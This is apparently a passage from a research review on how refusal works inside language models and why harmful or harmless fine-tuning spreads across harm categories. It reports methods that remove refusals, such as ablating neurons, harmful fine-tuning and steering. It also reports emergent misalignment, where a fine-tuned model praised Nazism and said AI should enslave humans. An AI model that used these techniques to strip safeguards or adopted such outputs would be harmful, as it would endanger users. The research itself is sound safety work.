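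Llama 2 hardly needed the extra examples. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its harmfulness directions being more alike across categories than those of the newer models. But on a separate set of user messages, the Llama 2 detector classified about 65% of the safe ones as harmful, compared with 20% for Qwen2.

The difference between models matters for the one-refusal repair because *Safety at One Shot* compared refusals from single categories only on Llama 2. If Llama 2's signals for different harm categories are unusually similar, the effect of a malware refusal may spread to more categories in Llama 2 than in Llama 3 or Qwen.

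### What is left after removing general harm

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (Shah et al., 2025) found that the harm signals of different categories have a substantial part in common. Park and colleagues later separated this shared part from the remainder to find out whether the remainder also affects a model's behavior.

They reduced the influence of topic by using matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one replaces the cannabis with heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 drawn from all the categories. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

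Difference-in-means then gave a harm direction for each category and one for general harm. To get the category residual, the researchers subtracted whatever part of the category's direction pointed along general harm:

r = v − (v · g)g

Here v is the category's harm direction, g is the general harm direction scaled to a length of 1, and v · g measures how far v extends along g. The residual is what remains of v after subtracting the part that lies along g. If g is (1, 0) and v is (3, 2), then v · g is 3 and the residual is (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2). The residual is always perpendicular to g at the layer where the researchers calculate it. They repeated the calculation for every layer of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

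They then added each residual to the activations for about 100 harmless instructions and again asked the models whether the instructions could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content increased "Certainly" answers the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five residuals (malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice) had little or no effect, so they seem to mostly represent the topic.

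The order of the categories was nearly the same in all three models, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 (1 means identical rankings). The order for refusals was less consistent, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. For example, the adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. This fits the other evidence that harm judgements are similar across models but lead to refusals in different ways.

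Qwen provides the clearest contrast:

| Residual added to harmless requests | Increase in judgements of harm | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

Illegal activity caused more refusals than hate, despite having a much smaller effect on judgements. It may take a weaker signal to change a one-word judgement than to make a model refuse an instruction it would normally answer. That could explain the result for hate alone, but not the difference between the two categories. The percentages fit a total of 99 requests, so there were only seven refusals for illegal activity and one for hate. The evidence for the gap in judgements is much stronger, and a second set of instructions gave similar results overall.

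Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which Qwen had refused the harmful request, so Qwen does refuse hateful requests. If the hate residual hardly causes refusals by itself, those refusals probably depend on the general part of the signal, or on the two parts together. The residual would still help the model classify a request as harmful.

These experiments probably exaggerate the natural effect of some residuals. Within each model, the researchers gave every residual the same strength, regardless of its size in the original harm direction. Qwen's answers also didn't change much until the strength was more than twice that used for the other two models. The results show what each residual can do when it is strong, but not how much it contributes to an ordinary refusal.

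A residual may not be unique to its category either, because removing one general direction leaves behind anything that only some categories share. The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects, and Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction for adult content worked on requests about hate. Both residuals might contain a common signal for offensive material. Some matched pairs also differ in tone, such as a post mocking an ethnic group and one celebrating it, so the hate residual could partly represent hostility.

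### How a perpendicular signal can strengthen general harm

Park and colleagues also added a residual at a single layer and measured the activations at all later layers. Most residuals made the later activations more similar to the general harm direction, and did so more than random directions that were also perpendicular to it. Adding residuals in the middle or later layers usually had the largest effect.

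This is possible even though the researchers had removed everything that pointed along the general harm direction, because a residual is perpendicular to that direction only at the layer where they add it. Each later layer transforms the activations it receives and can turn one kind of signal into another.

In a simplified example, activations have two numbers, the first for general harm and the second for hate. A residual with only a hate signal is (0, 1). If the next layer adds half of the hate signal to general harm, the residual becomes (0.5, 1), and its cosine similarity with general harm rises from 0 to 0.45. The hate signal has, in effect, served as evidence that the request is harmful.

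Real layers are more complicated, and Park and colleagues did not identify the parts that perform this conversion. But their result shows that explanations based on category signals and on a general harm signal can both be right, because a category signal can be distinct at one layer and feed a shared signal at a later one. Fine-tuning that changes only the category signal could therefore still affect the general harm signal in later layers.

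### One refusal direction or several

More recent work finds more than one direction that can produce refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal with cones that each contain many directions, rather than with a single line. Russinovich and colleagues used four directions to represent the refusal subspace that rotated during harmful fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction and some of Park and colleagues' residuals also trigger refusals, although they differ from the usual refusal direction.

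These findings can be consistent with the original result if several harm signals all pass through one late refusal signal. Strengthening any of the harm signals could then make a model refuse, so researchers would find several directions that trigger refusal. Erasing the late signal would still stop refusals whatever their cause.

The directions could also be separate refusal mechanisms, each able to work without the others. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to erase the late signal and then strengthen each of the other directions. If the model started refusing again, at least one of those directions could cause refusal without the late signal.

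### A partly separate circuit for suicide

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons behind refusals in Qwen3-4B. They found that 50 neurons, 0.014% of those they considered, largely controlled the model's stock refusal. Disabling these neurons changed the form of the answer to 80% of 520 harmful requests. Most of the changed answers replaced a standard apology with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three answers complied, all with disclaimers.

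In a smaller test, the researchers counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance. They looked at only the first 60 tokens of each answer and may have counted warnings as compliance, which would explain the difference. Either way, the neurons seem to control the usual wording of a refusal more than the decision not to help.

The effect was similar for chemical and biological harm, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, as one would expect if the categories share a response. But when the researchers searched again with requests about suicide, only 66% of the neurons they found were also in the general set. The most important general neuron did not rank among the top 500 for suicide. Disabling the general set also made the model refuse more clearly in seven of 17 suicide cases where its answers had been ambiguous.

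This is the study's best evidence for a separate circuit, but it comes from 17 requests and one model. Two random halves of a larger general test set produced neuron sets with 94% overlap, so 66% is low by comparison. Some of the difference could be noise, because rankings from so few requests are less reliable.

Suicide is also an unusual harm category because developers often want a model to offer support and suggest sources of help instead of giving a standard refusal. The method selects neurons by their effect on the first word of the answer, so Liu and colleagues may have found neurons that produce a different kind of reply rather than neurons that recognize a separate kind of harm. Comparing requests about fraud and malware would be a better test, because a model would normally refuse both in the same way.

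The 50-neuron pattern doesn't appear in every model. Disabling 50 neurons had a weaker effect in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Refusals may still share a mechanism in those models, but it must be more spread out or lie in parts of the model that this method doesn't reach.

### Refusing chosen categories only

A common refusal response doesn't force a model to refuse every category. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added refusals to selected kinds of request without changing any weights. Their method needs two directions, a condition vector that recognizes a kind of request and a refusal vector that produces the refusal:

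new activations = old activations + switch × strength × refusal vector

The switch is 1 if the request matches the condition vector closely enough and 0 otherwise. The researchers found the refusal vector by attaching typical refusals and typical compliant openings to 100 harmless instructions, so the vector contained no information about any harm category.

They first made a condition vector for harmful requests in general. On three of the models they tested, refusals rose sharply for harmful requests but very little for harmless ones.

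| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% to 90.7% | 0.0% to 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% to 86.2% | 5.2% to 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% to 83.3% | 1.0% to 2.4% |

The researchers then made condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. With these they could make a model refuse requests in any one category, or any combination of categories, and still answer the rest. They used the same refusal vector each time and changed only the condition.

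Lee and colleagues found that categories with a distinctive meaning were easier to separate. When they tried to make a model answer requests from only one category and refuse everything else, they had more success with hate speech than with legal opinions, which were closer in meaning to the other categories. Fine-tuning might follow the same pattern, with more spillover between categories that a model represents in similar ways.

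Health advice and legal opinions aren't necessarily harmful, so these condition vectors detect topics rather than harms. The experiment shows that a model's activations contain enough information to refuse by category, and that one refusal vector can work for several categories. But the researchers added the mechanism that triggers refusal, so the result isn't evidence that safety training creates one.

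Models refuse harmful requests more often in some categories than in others, but refusal rates alone don't show why. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated 121 models on 46 tests. On tests of whether models answer harmful requests safely, a model's score in its best category was on average 16.8 points above its score in its worst. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others. On tests of over-refusal, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 41.1 points.

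Deniz and colleagues conclude that safety training overfits to familiar risks, but a gap between the best and worst category can also arise by chance. If a model's true score were 95% in each of ten categories, with 50 prompts per category, the measured gap would still average roughly nine points. Some categories may also contain more borderline requests. Even a real difference could occur with a shared refusal mechanism, because the model may recognize some harms better than others. The larger gap for over-refusal would also be consistent with this if harmless requests with alarming words trigger some harm signals more often.

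### Several detectors and a common response

Together, these results suggest a model of refusal with several harm detectors and a common response. The detectors respond to different kinds of harm and partly feed a general harm signal. If the combined signal is strong enough, it triggers the refusal:

refusal strength = a × general harm + b × category signal − threshold

The language model refuses when the result is above zero. The weight a is the same for every harm category, while each category has its own b. In Qwen, b would be very small for hate, because the hate residual caused hardly any refusals. This is a simplification, but it separates three changes that fine-tuning on fraud alone could make.

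| What changes | After harmful fine-tuning on fraud | After safety fine-tuning on fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the fraud signal | Compliance rises for fraud | Refusals rise for fraud |
| Weight of general harm | Compliance rises for all harms | Refusals rise for all harms |
| Threshold of the common response | Compliance rises for all harms | Refusals rise for all harms, and eventually for harmless requests |

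Harmful fine-tuning of an aligned model should usually weaken its refusals across many harm categories. When a model is fine-tuned on fraud, the data contains nothing to preserve its other refusals, as was also true of training on a single fake-news request. Raising the refusal threshold or weakening the general harm signal therefore works as well as weakening the fraud signal alone.

The model should still start complying with the trained category first, because training lowers that category's weight as well as raising the shared threshold. Leaving out general harm for simplicity, suppose that fraud and hate speech both have a category signal of 1, a weight of 3 and a threshold of 1. Their refusal strengths are both 3 − 1 = 2. Each round of training on fraud lowers the fraud weight by 0.5 and raises the threshold by 0.5. After three rounds, the strength is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 for fraud and 3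 − 2.5 = 0.5 for hate speech, so the model complies only with fraud. After five rounds, the strengths are −3 and −0.5, and it complies with both. It would still refuse a category with a weight of 4, whose strength would be 0.5.

Measurements during training could test this prediction. It also fits the finding that refusals of requests about sexual crimes and terrorism partly survived training on fake news, if the signals for those categories were stronger at the start.

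The effects of safety fine-tuning should depend more on what the model has already learned. In a model stripped of its refusals, the detectors and their connections may be intact, and only the threshold may be too high. In the example above, lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 2.5 would restore refusals of hate speech, even if the training example were about something else. Harmless requests, with a signal of 0, would stay well below the threshold. The low-rank gradients of refusals are also consistent with this explanation, because a shared response would need only a few kinds of adjustment.

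A model with no earlier safety training also has to learn the connections between harm signals and refusal. Training it to refuse fraud could connect only the fraud signal to refusal, in which case refusal wouldn't spread to other harm categories. The training could also connect a general harm signal to refusal, and then refusal would spread to other categories without the model refusing many harmless requests. If the training mainly lowered the threshold for refusing, the model would refuse more requests in other categories but also more harmless ones. Spillover should therefore vary more in this kind of safety fine-tuning than in harmful fine-tuning, and it should depend on the training category and on the harmless examples in the data.

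Training on harmless examples about the same topic would penalize both a low refusal threshold and refusing based on topic alone. Refusals should then spread without much over-refusal, as they did from direct harm to social bias in Shayegani and colleagues' vision-language model. But that model already had safety training, so the result doesn't clearly show whether a model can learn new connections.

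By the same reasoning, a model should be able to learn to comply only with fraud requests if the training also rewarded it for refusing other harmful requests. This should work better for separating fraud from hate speech than from economic harm, because the signals for fraud and economic harm are probably more alike.

A direct test would fine-tune an aligned model to comply only with fraud requests and measure its harm and refusal signals in every category during training. If the model has category-specific harm detectors that feed a common refusal response, the harm signals should remain largely stable while the refusal signal weakens across categories. If the model stopped refusing hate speech requests while its refusal signal for them stayed strong, the cause would have to lie after the common response or outside it.

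## Explanations that need no shared safety mechanism

Spillover has possible explanations besides the model of several harm detectors and a common refusal response. Training might change only the opening words of answers, or it might shift the model's general character. Refusals might be so fragile that almost any further training weakens them. Some of the measured spillover might also come from overlapping categories, crude judges and chance. Each explanation fits part of the evidence, but some describe a shared mechanism in different terms rather than ruling one out.

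### The opening words of an answer

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that a Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". A language model chooses each token partly based on the tokens before it, so an answer that begins with a refusal will probably continue as one, whatever the harm category.

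A simplified formula shows how much can depend on the opening:

probability of a harmful answer = probability of a compliant opening × probability of harmful content after it

Suppose a model begins to comply with 80% of harmful requests and goes on to produce harmful content in 90% of those cases, so that 72% of its replies are harmful (0.8 × 0.9). If safety training lowers the chance of a compliant opening to 1% and leaves the second probability alone, 0.9% of replies are harmful. Harmful fine-tuning can then undo all of this by making compliant openings more likely again. If refusals of fraud and of hate speech both begin with "I cannot", training that makes those words less likely for fraud could easily make them less likely for hate speech too.

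Even models without safety training tend to keep refusing once an answer begins with a refusal. Starting a pretrained Llama 2 model's answers with "I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 16.4%, and doing the same with a pretrained Gemma model reduced it from 85.4% to 8.7%. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing rarely go on to help.

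Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The training changed the model's probabilities for the first few tokens far more than for later ones, and the ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the ASR ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after full training without the penalty. The penalty only slightly reduced how well the model learned harmless tasks such as summarizing dialogues, so it had not blocked learning in general.

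The same protection worked less well in a later test. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained four newer models on maths problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. The table shows each model's ASR on HarmBench.

| Model | Before | After ordinary training | After training with the opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
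| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% |

Protecting the opening words helped every model, but for Llama 3.1 8B it prevented only 8.5 points of a 77.5-point rise. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Wang and colleagues were testing the method as a competitor to their own and used 500 harmful examples instead of 100. Still, much of the damage in these models seems not to have depended on the opening words.

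Wang and colleagues also identified 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", that an aligned Qwen model favored much more than its pretrained version did when answering harmful requests. Making these tokens more likely lowered the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while banning them raised it only to 41.5%. The researchers conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens, but the small effect of banning them suggests that the model's existing safety mostly didn't depend on them. The test also seems to have used the pretrained version, since the aligned one had an ASR of only 3% on the same benchmark. If so, it provides little evidence about what an aligned model's refusals depend on.

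Some refusals don't need a stock opening. Kim and Kim's models learned from reasons alone to refuse harmful requests. Conversely, the coding model in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* often began with a refusal but then produced harmful content. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) also shows that safeguards acting only on the opening words can fail.

Safety training can also reach beyond the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a safety training method that suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even when its answer had already begun with harmful text. In tests with such beginnings, the ASR fell from between 42% and 57% to below 5%. But harmful fine-tuning still removed this model's safeguards, so a shallow safeguard is not the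 only reason that harmful fine-tuning works.

The larger gap in this explanation is that opening words don't determine which requests a model refuses. The model has to distinguish two requests before it can answer one with "I cannot" and the other with "Sure". Zhao and colleagues found a harm signal at the end of the request, before the answer began. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer progresses.

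So the opening words are probably the visible part of a common refusal response. If signals from many harm categories make the same few words more likely, a change in how likely those words are will affect all the categories. Researchers could describe that change equally well as a weaker refusal direction or a less likely "I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly suggests that safety training should connect recognizing harm to recovery throughout the answer.

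To separate the effect of shared wording from that of a shared internal response, researchers could teach a model to refuse fraud, malware and hate speech requests in completely different words, then train it to comply with fraud requests. If the other refusals survived much better than in a model with uniform refusals, shared wording would explain much of the spillover. If they disappeared just as quickly, the common cause would have to be earlier in the model's processing than the wording.

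### A change of character

Fine-tuning might also change what kind of assistant the model acts as. A model that learns to help with fraud could be learning to behave like someone who doesn't care about harm, and someone like that would help with malware too. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects of this kind.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or warning. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of harmless questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before training. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

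In emergent misalignment, the model introduces harm in response to an innocent question, whereas in harmful compliance it supplies something harmful that the user requested, such as malware. A benchmark of harmful requests measures only harmful compliance. Betley and colleagues compared the two behaviors by training other models to comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Answers to harmful requests | Answers to harmless questions |
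|---|---|---|
| Original model | Mostly refuses | Normal |
| Trained on insecure code | Still refuses, typically | Often malicious |
| Trained to comply with harmful requests | Complies | Without the same broad misalignment |

The models in the last row mostly weren't malicious towards ordinary users, which is evidence against the idea that compliance with fraud spread to other categories because the models had become malicious. The insecure-code models are equally strong evidence against it, since they had become malicious but still refused harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments also suggested that malice and compliance with harmful requests are largely distinct. A more recent benchmark, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), likewise separates harms defined by refusal, such as requests for weapons information, from other kinds of misalignment, such as agreeing with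 statements in favor of seeking power.

An obedient character fits harmful compliance better than a malicious one does, because it would do whatever a user asks in every category but would have no reason to give dangerous advice unprompted. Kabir and Tiganj's altered models also went along with false premises, as an obedient assistant might. When Qi and colleagues trained two models on data that presented the assistant as completely obedient, the models' ASR rose from 0% to about 80%. But that training also changed how the answers began, so the opening words could explain the result equally well. In *Safety Offset Learning*, apparently the same kind of data barely increased harmfulness in three newer models.

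Obedience doesn't easily explain why refusals of requests about sexual crimes and terrorism partly survived training on fake news. It also doesn't explain why harmful compliance remained after Kabir and Tiganj trained away most of the acceptance of false premises.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reviews several teams' research on the internal causes of emergent misalignment and considers the hypothesis that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behavior. One team found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues compare such features to the single direction that controls refusal. In both cases, a small internal change affects behavior across many topics.

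The character explanation is therefore compatible with a shared mechanism, but that mechanism need not be a safety mechanism. A feature for a toxic character could affect many harmful behaviors without being part of what makes a model refuse. An obedient character is harder to distinguish from a higher refusal threshold, because both lead the model to comply in every harm category. But an obedient character should also affect behavior unrelated to harm, such as by making the model give in more easily when a user wrongly corrects its arithmetic.

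Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to require earlier safety training either. Betley and colleagues also produced it in a pretrained model that had no alignment training, although *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets it as the erosion of existing alignment. They had to place the questions inside a programming task to get usable answers, and some answers were hard to classify as either insecure code or misalignment. Still, the result suggests that part of what links different harmful behaviors comes from pretraining.

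### Refusals lost through harmless training

Models can stop refusing harmful requests without being trained on harmful content. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on ordinary tasks.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
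| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |

If any training weakens refusals, a model trained to comply with fraud requests may start to comply with hate speech requests just because it was trained more.

The table shows why each model needs its own baseline. Training on dialogue summaries raised Llama 2's ASR by 22 points and Gemma's by 0.2. If training on fraud raised ASR on hate speech prompts by 20 points, the rise would be unremarkable in Llama 2 but good evidence in Gemma that the fraud examples caused it. The net spillover ratio accounts for this difference by subtracting the effect of harmless training. The harmless data should also resemble the harmful data in length and format, since summaries and maths problems had very different effects on the same model.

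Harmless training doesn't always make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on thousands of examples to sort news articles by topic. Its attack success rate rose only from 7.0% to 8.0% on HarmBench and fell from 1.6% to 1.3% on StrongREJECT. The general effects of fine-tuning therefore can't explain the much larger effects of harmful training in such a model.

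Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the process of fine-tuning or from the content of the data. They trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on ordinary instructions with answers written by people or by another model, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. They then had the Llama model answer the same instructions and trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose only slightly above its starting level and was much lower than with the original answers. They conclude that the new content matters more than the process.

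This result may have another explanation. The researchers describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained versions. A pretrained model often continues a request or writes something irrelevant instead of answering, and SORRY-Bench counts an unusable answer as a refusal. Training on good answers would then raise the harmfulness score by teaching the model to follow instructions, while training on its own answers would teach it very little. If they did use the pretrained versions, the experiment is weak evidence that harmless training removes refusals.

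*Safety Offset Learning* gives a more precise account of when harmless data is dangerous. It compares training on ordinary harmless requests with training on harmless requests that the aligned model tended to refuse beforehand. Both sets were paired with ordinary, helpful answers. A judge then rated the trained models' answers to AdvBench from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless requests it tended to refuse | Harmful data |
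|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Training on ordinary data left all three models close to the lowest possible score. Training models to answer harmless requests they had tended to refuse had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 refused 34.2% of these requests before the training and 1.9% afterwards, and this new willingness to answer evidently extended to harmful requests. The effect was far weaker when the model could fit the new answers using a superficial feature of the examples. The effects of cybercrime training may have spread poorly between harm categories for a similar reason, if the model relied on technical vocabulary.

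These results make it harder to choose a single baseline. Training on ordinary harmless data shows how much the model changes from further training alone. Training on answers to harmless requests that the model refuses shows how much it changes from learning to answer where it used to refuse. An experiment on fraud would ideally include both controls, because the difference between the effects of fraud training and the second control would be the best estimate of what the harmful content adds.

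The second control also supports a shared mechanism. If over-refusal of harmless requests and justified refusal of harmful ones depended on separate mechanisms, training on over-refusal should have left justified refusal intact. In the model of harm detectors and a common response, both kinds of training could raise the same refusal threshold. This part of the weakening of refusals is therefore not a rival explanation, since it may be the shared mechanism responding to different training examples.

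The researchers also compared the changes in Llama 3.1's parameters, but this evidence is less clear. In one type of weight matrix, the changes from two harmful datasets had a cosine similarity of only 0.26, while one of those datasets had a similarity of 0.29 to ordinary harmless training. In the 5% of weights where the two kinds of harmless training differed most, training on refused requests resembled harmful training more than ordinary harmless training did, but the gaps were small (0.13 versus 0.04 for one harmful dataset, 0.23 versus 0.20 for the other). Similar parameter changes therefore can't yet show that two datasets acted on the same refusal mechanism.

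General wear explains little about safety fine-tuning. It can explain why refusals disappear in categories outside the training data, but not why safety training on direct harm taught a vision-language model to refuse requests based on social bias, or why refusals return after training on a single example.

### Effects of measurement

Poor measurement can make spillover appear where there is none, or make a narrow effect look broad. This can happen when training and test categories overlap or when scores are pooled. The early harmful fine-tuning studies had both problems.

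Judges that search for refusal phrases can also make answers look more harmful than they are. In one experiment in *Safety Offset Learning*, 94% of answers contained no refusal phrase, which gave an ASR of 94%, but the average harmfulness rating was only 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 5. With that average, at most about 37% of answers could have received a 5, so more than half of the answers counted as successful attacks did not receive the highest rating.

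Compliance may be a better indicator of harm in some categories than in others. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of the models' answers to hate-speech requests, using a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. As training continued, the Llama model fulfilled more requests across the whole benchmark, but the average toxicity of its answers to hate-speech requests hardly changed. It answered one request for political insults with a harmless remark about the economy, and the benchmark's judge counted the request as fulfilled. Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. A transfer matrix based on compliance could therefore show the same spillover to hate speech in two models that differ greatly in the harm they produce.

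Chance is most likely to produce large apparent changes in tables with many small categories. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of complying with each request in SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, both before and after training. With ten requests per category, each category has about a 13% chance of appearing to rise by 30 percentage points or more, so on average about six of the 44 would. This is close to a worst case, because models answer many requests the same way every time. Still, a researcher who reported only the largest increases could mistake noise for a pattern.

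Differences between training runs add to this. Scores vary between random seeds, and Fraser and colleagues found that they also vary when the same model is tested repeatedly, usually more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model responded to a racist request by criticizing the user on one attempt and writing racist abuse on another. They recommend running one experiment several times rather than running many models once each. Most transfer matrices so far, including the circuit-breaker matrix, don't include such repeats.

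Commercial services can affect how harmfulness is measured. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on harmless data, its harmfulness score fell, possibly because OpenAI had added its own safeguards. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account, apparently because of the benchmark's ten questions about political persuasion, and the researchers dropped those questions from the rest of the tests. A pooled score from a commercial model may reflect the company's filters as well as any change in the model.

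After training on one fake-news request, GPT-OSS-20B became more compliant in every category, mostly by a wide margin. Noise should raise the attack success rate in some categories and lower it in others, and neither chance nor a modestly inaccurate judge could plausibly produce a change that large. Overlap between categories is also an unlikely cause, since a fake-news request has little in common with most of them.

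Measurement problems are a much better explanation for small differences, such as privacy spreading slightly less than fraud, or one category having a spillover ratio of 0.7 and another 0.8. They also weaken comparisons between safety fine-tuning and harmful fine-tuning when the experiments used different judges. An apparent 20-point gap between the two could disappear if researchers scored both with the same judge and repeated each run.

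### Rival causes and different descriptions

Only some of these explanations are alternatives to a shared safety mechanism. If overlapping data or a bad judge fully accounted for a result, there would be no spillover to explain. Damage from general training would also be an alternative if harmless data that the model already answered had the same effect as harmful data, but it clearly did not in the models from *Safety Offset Learning*.

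The opening words and the obedient character may describe the same change at different levels. A model that has learned to comply with fraud might start more answers with "Sure", look more obedient to a user and have a weaker refusal signal in its activations, all because of one change. To find out which of these matters most, researchers could fine-tune a model on fraud while holding one of them fixed, then measure every other category. Qi and colleagues protected the opening words, but they used mixed harmful data and reported pooled scores. Repeating their experiment with only fraud data and separate scores for each category would show whether the protection stops compliance from spreading to hate speech or only slows the model's learning of fraud.
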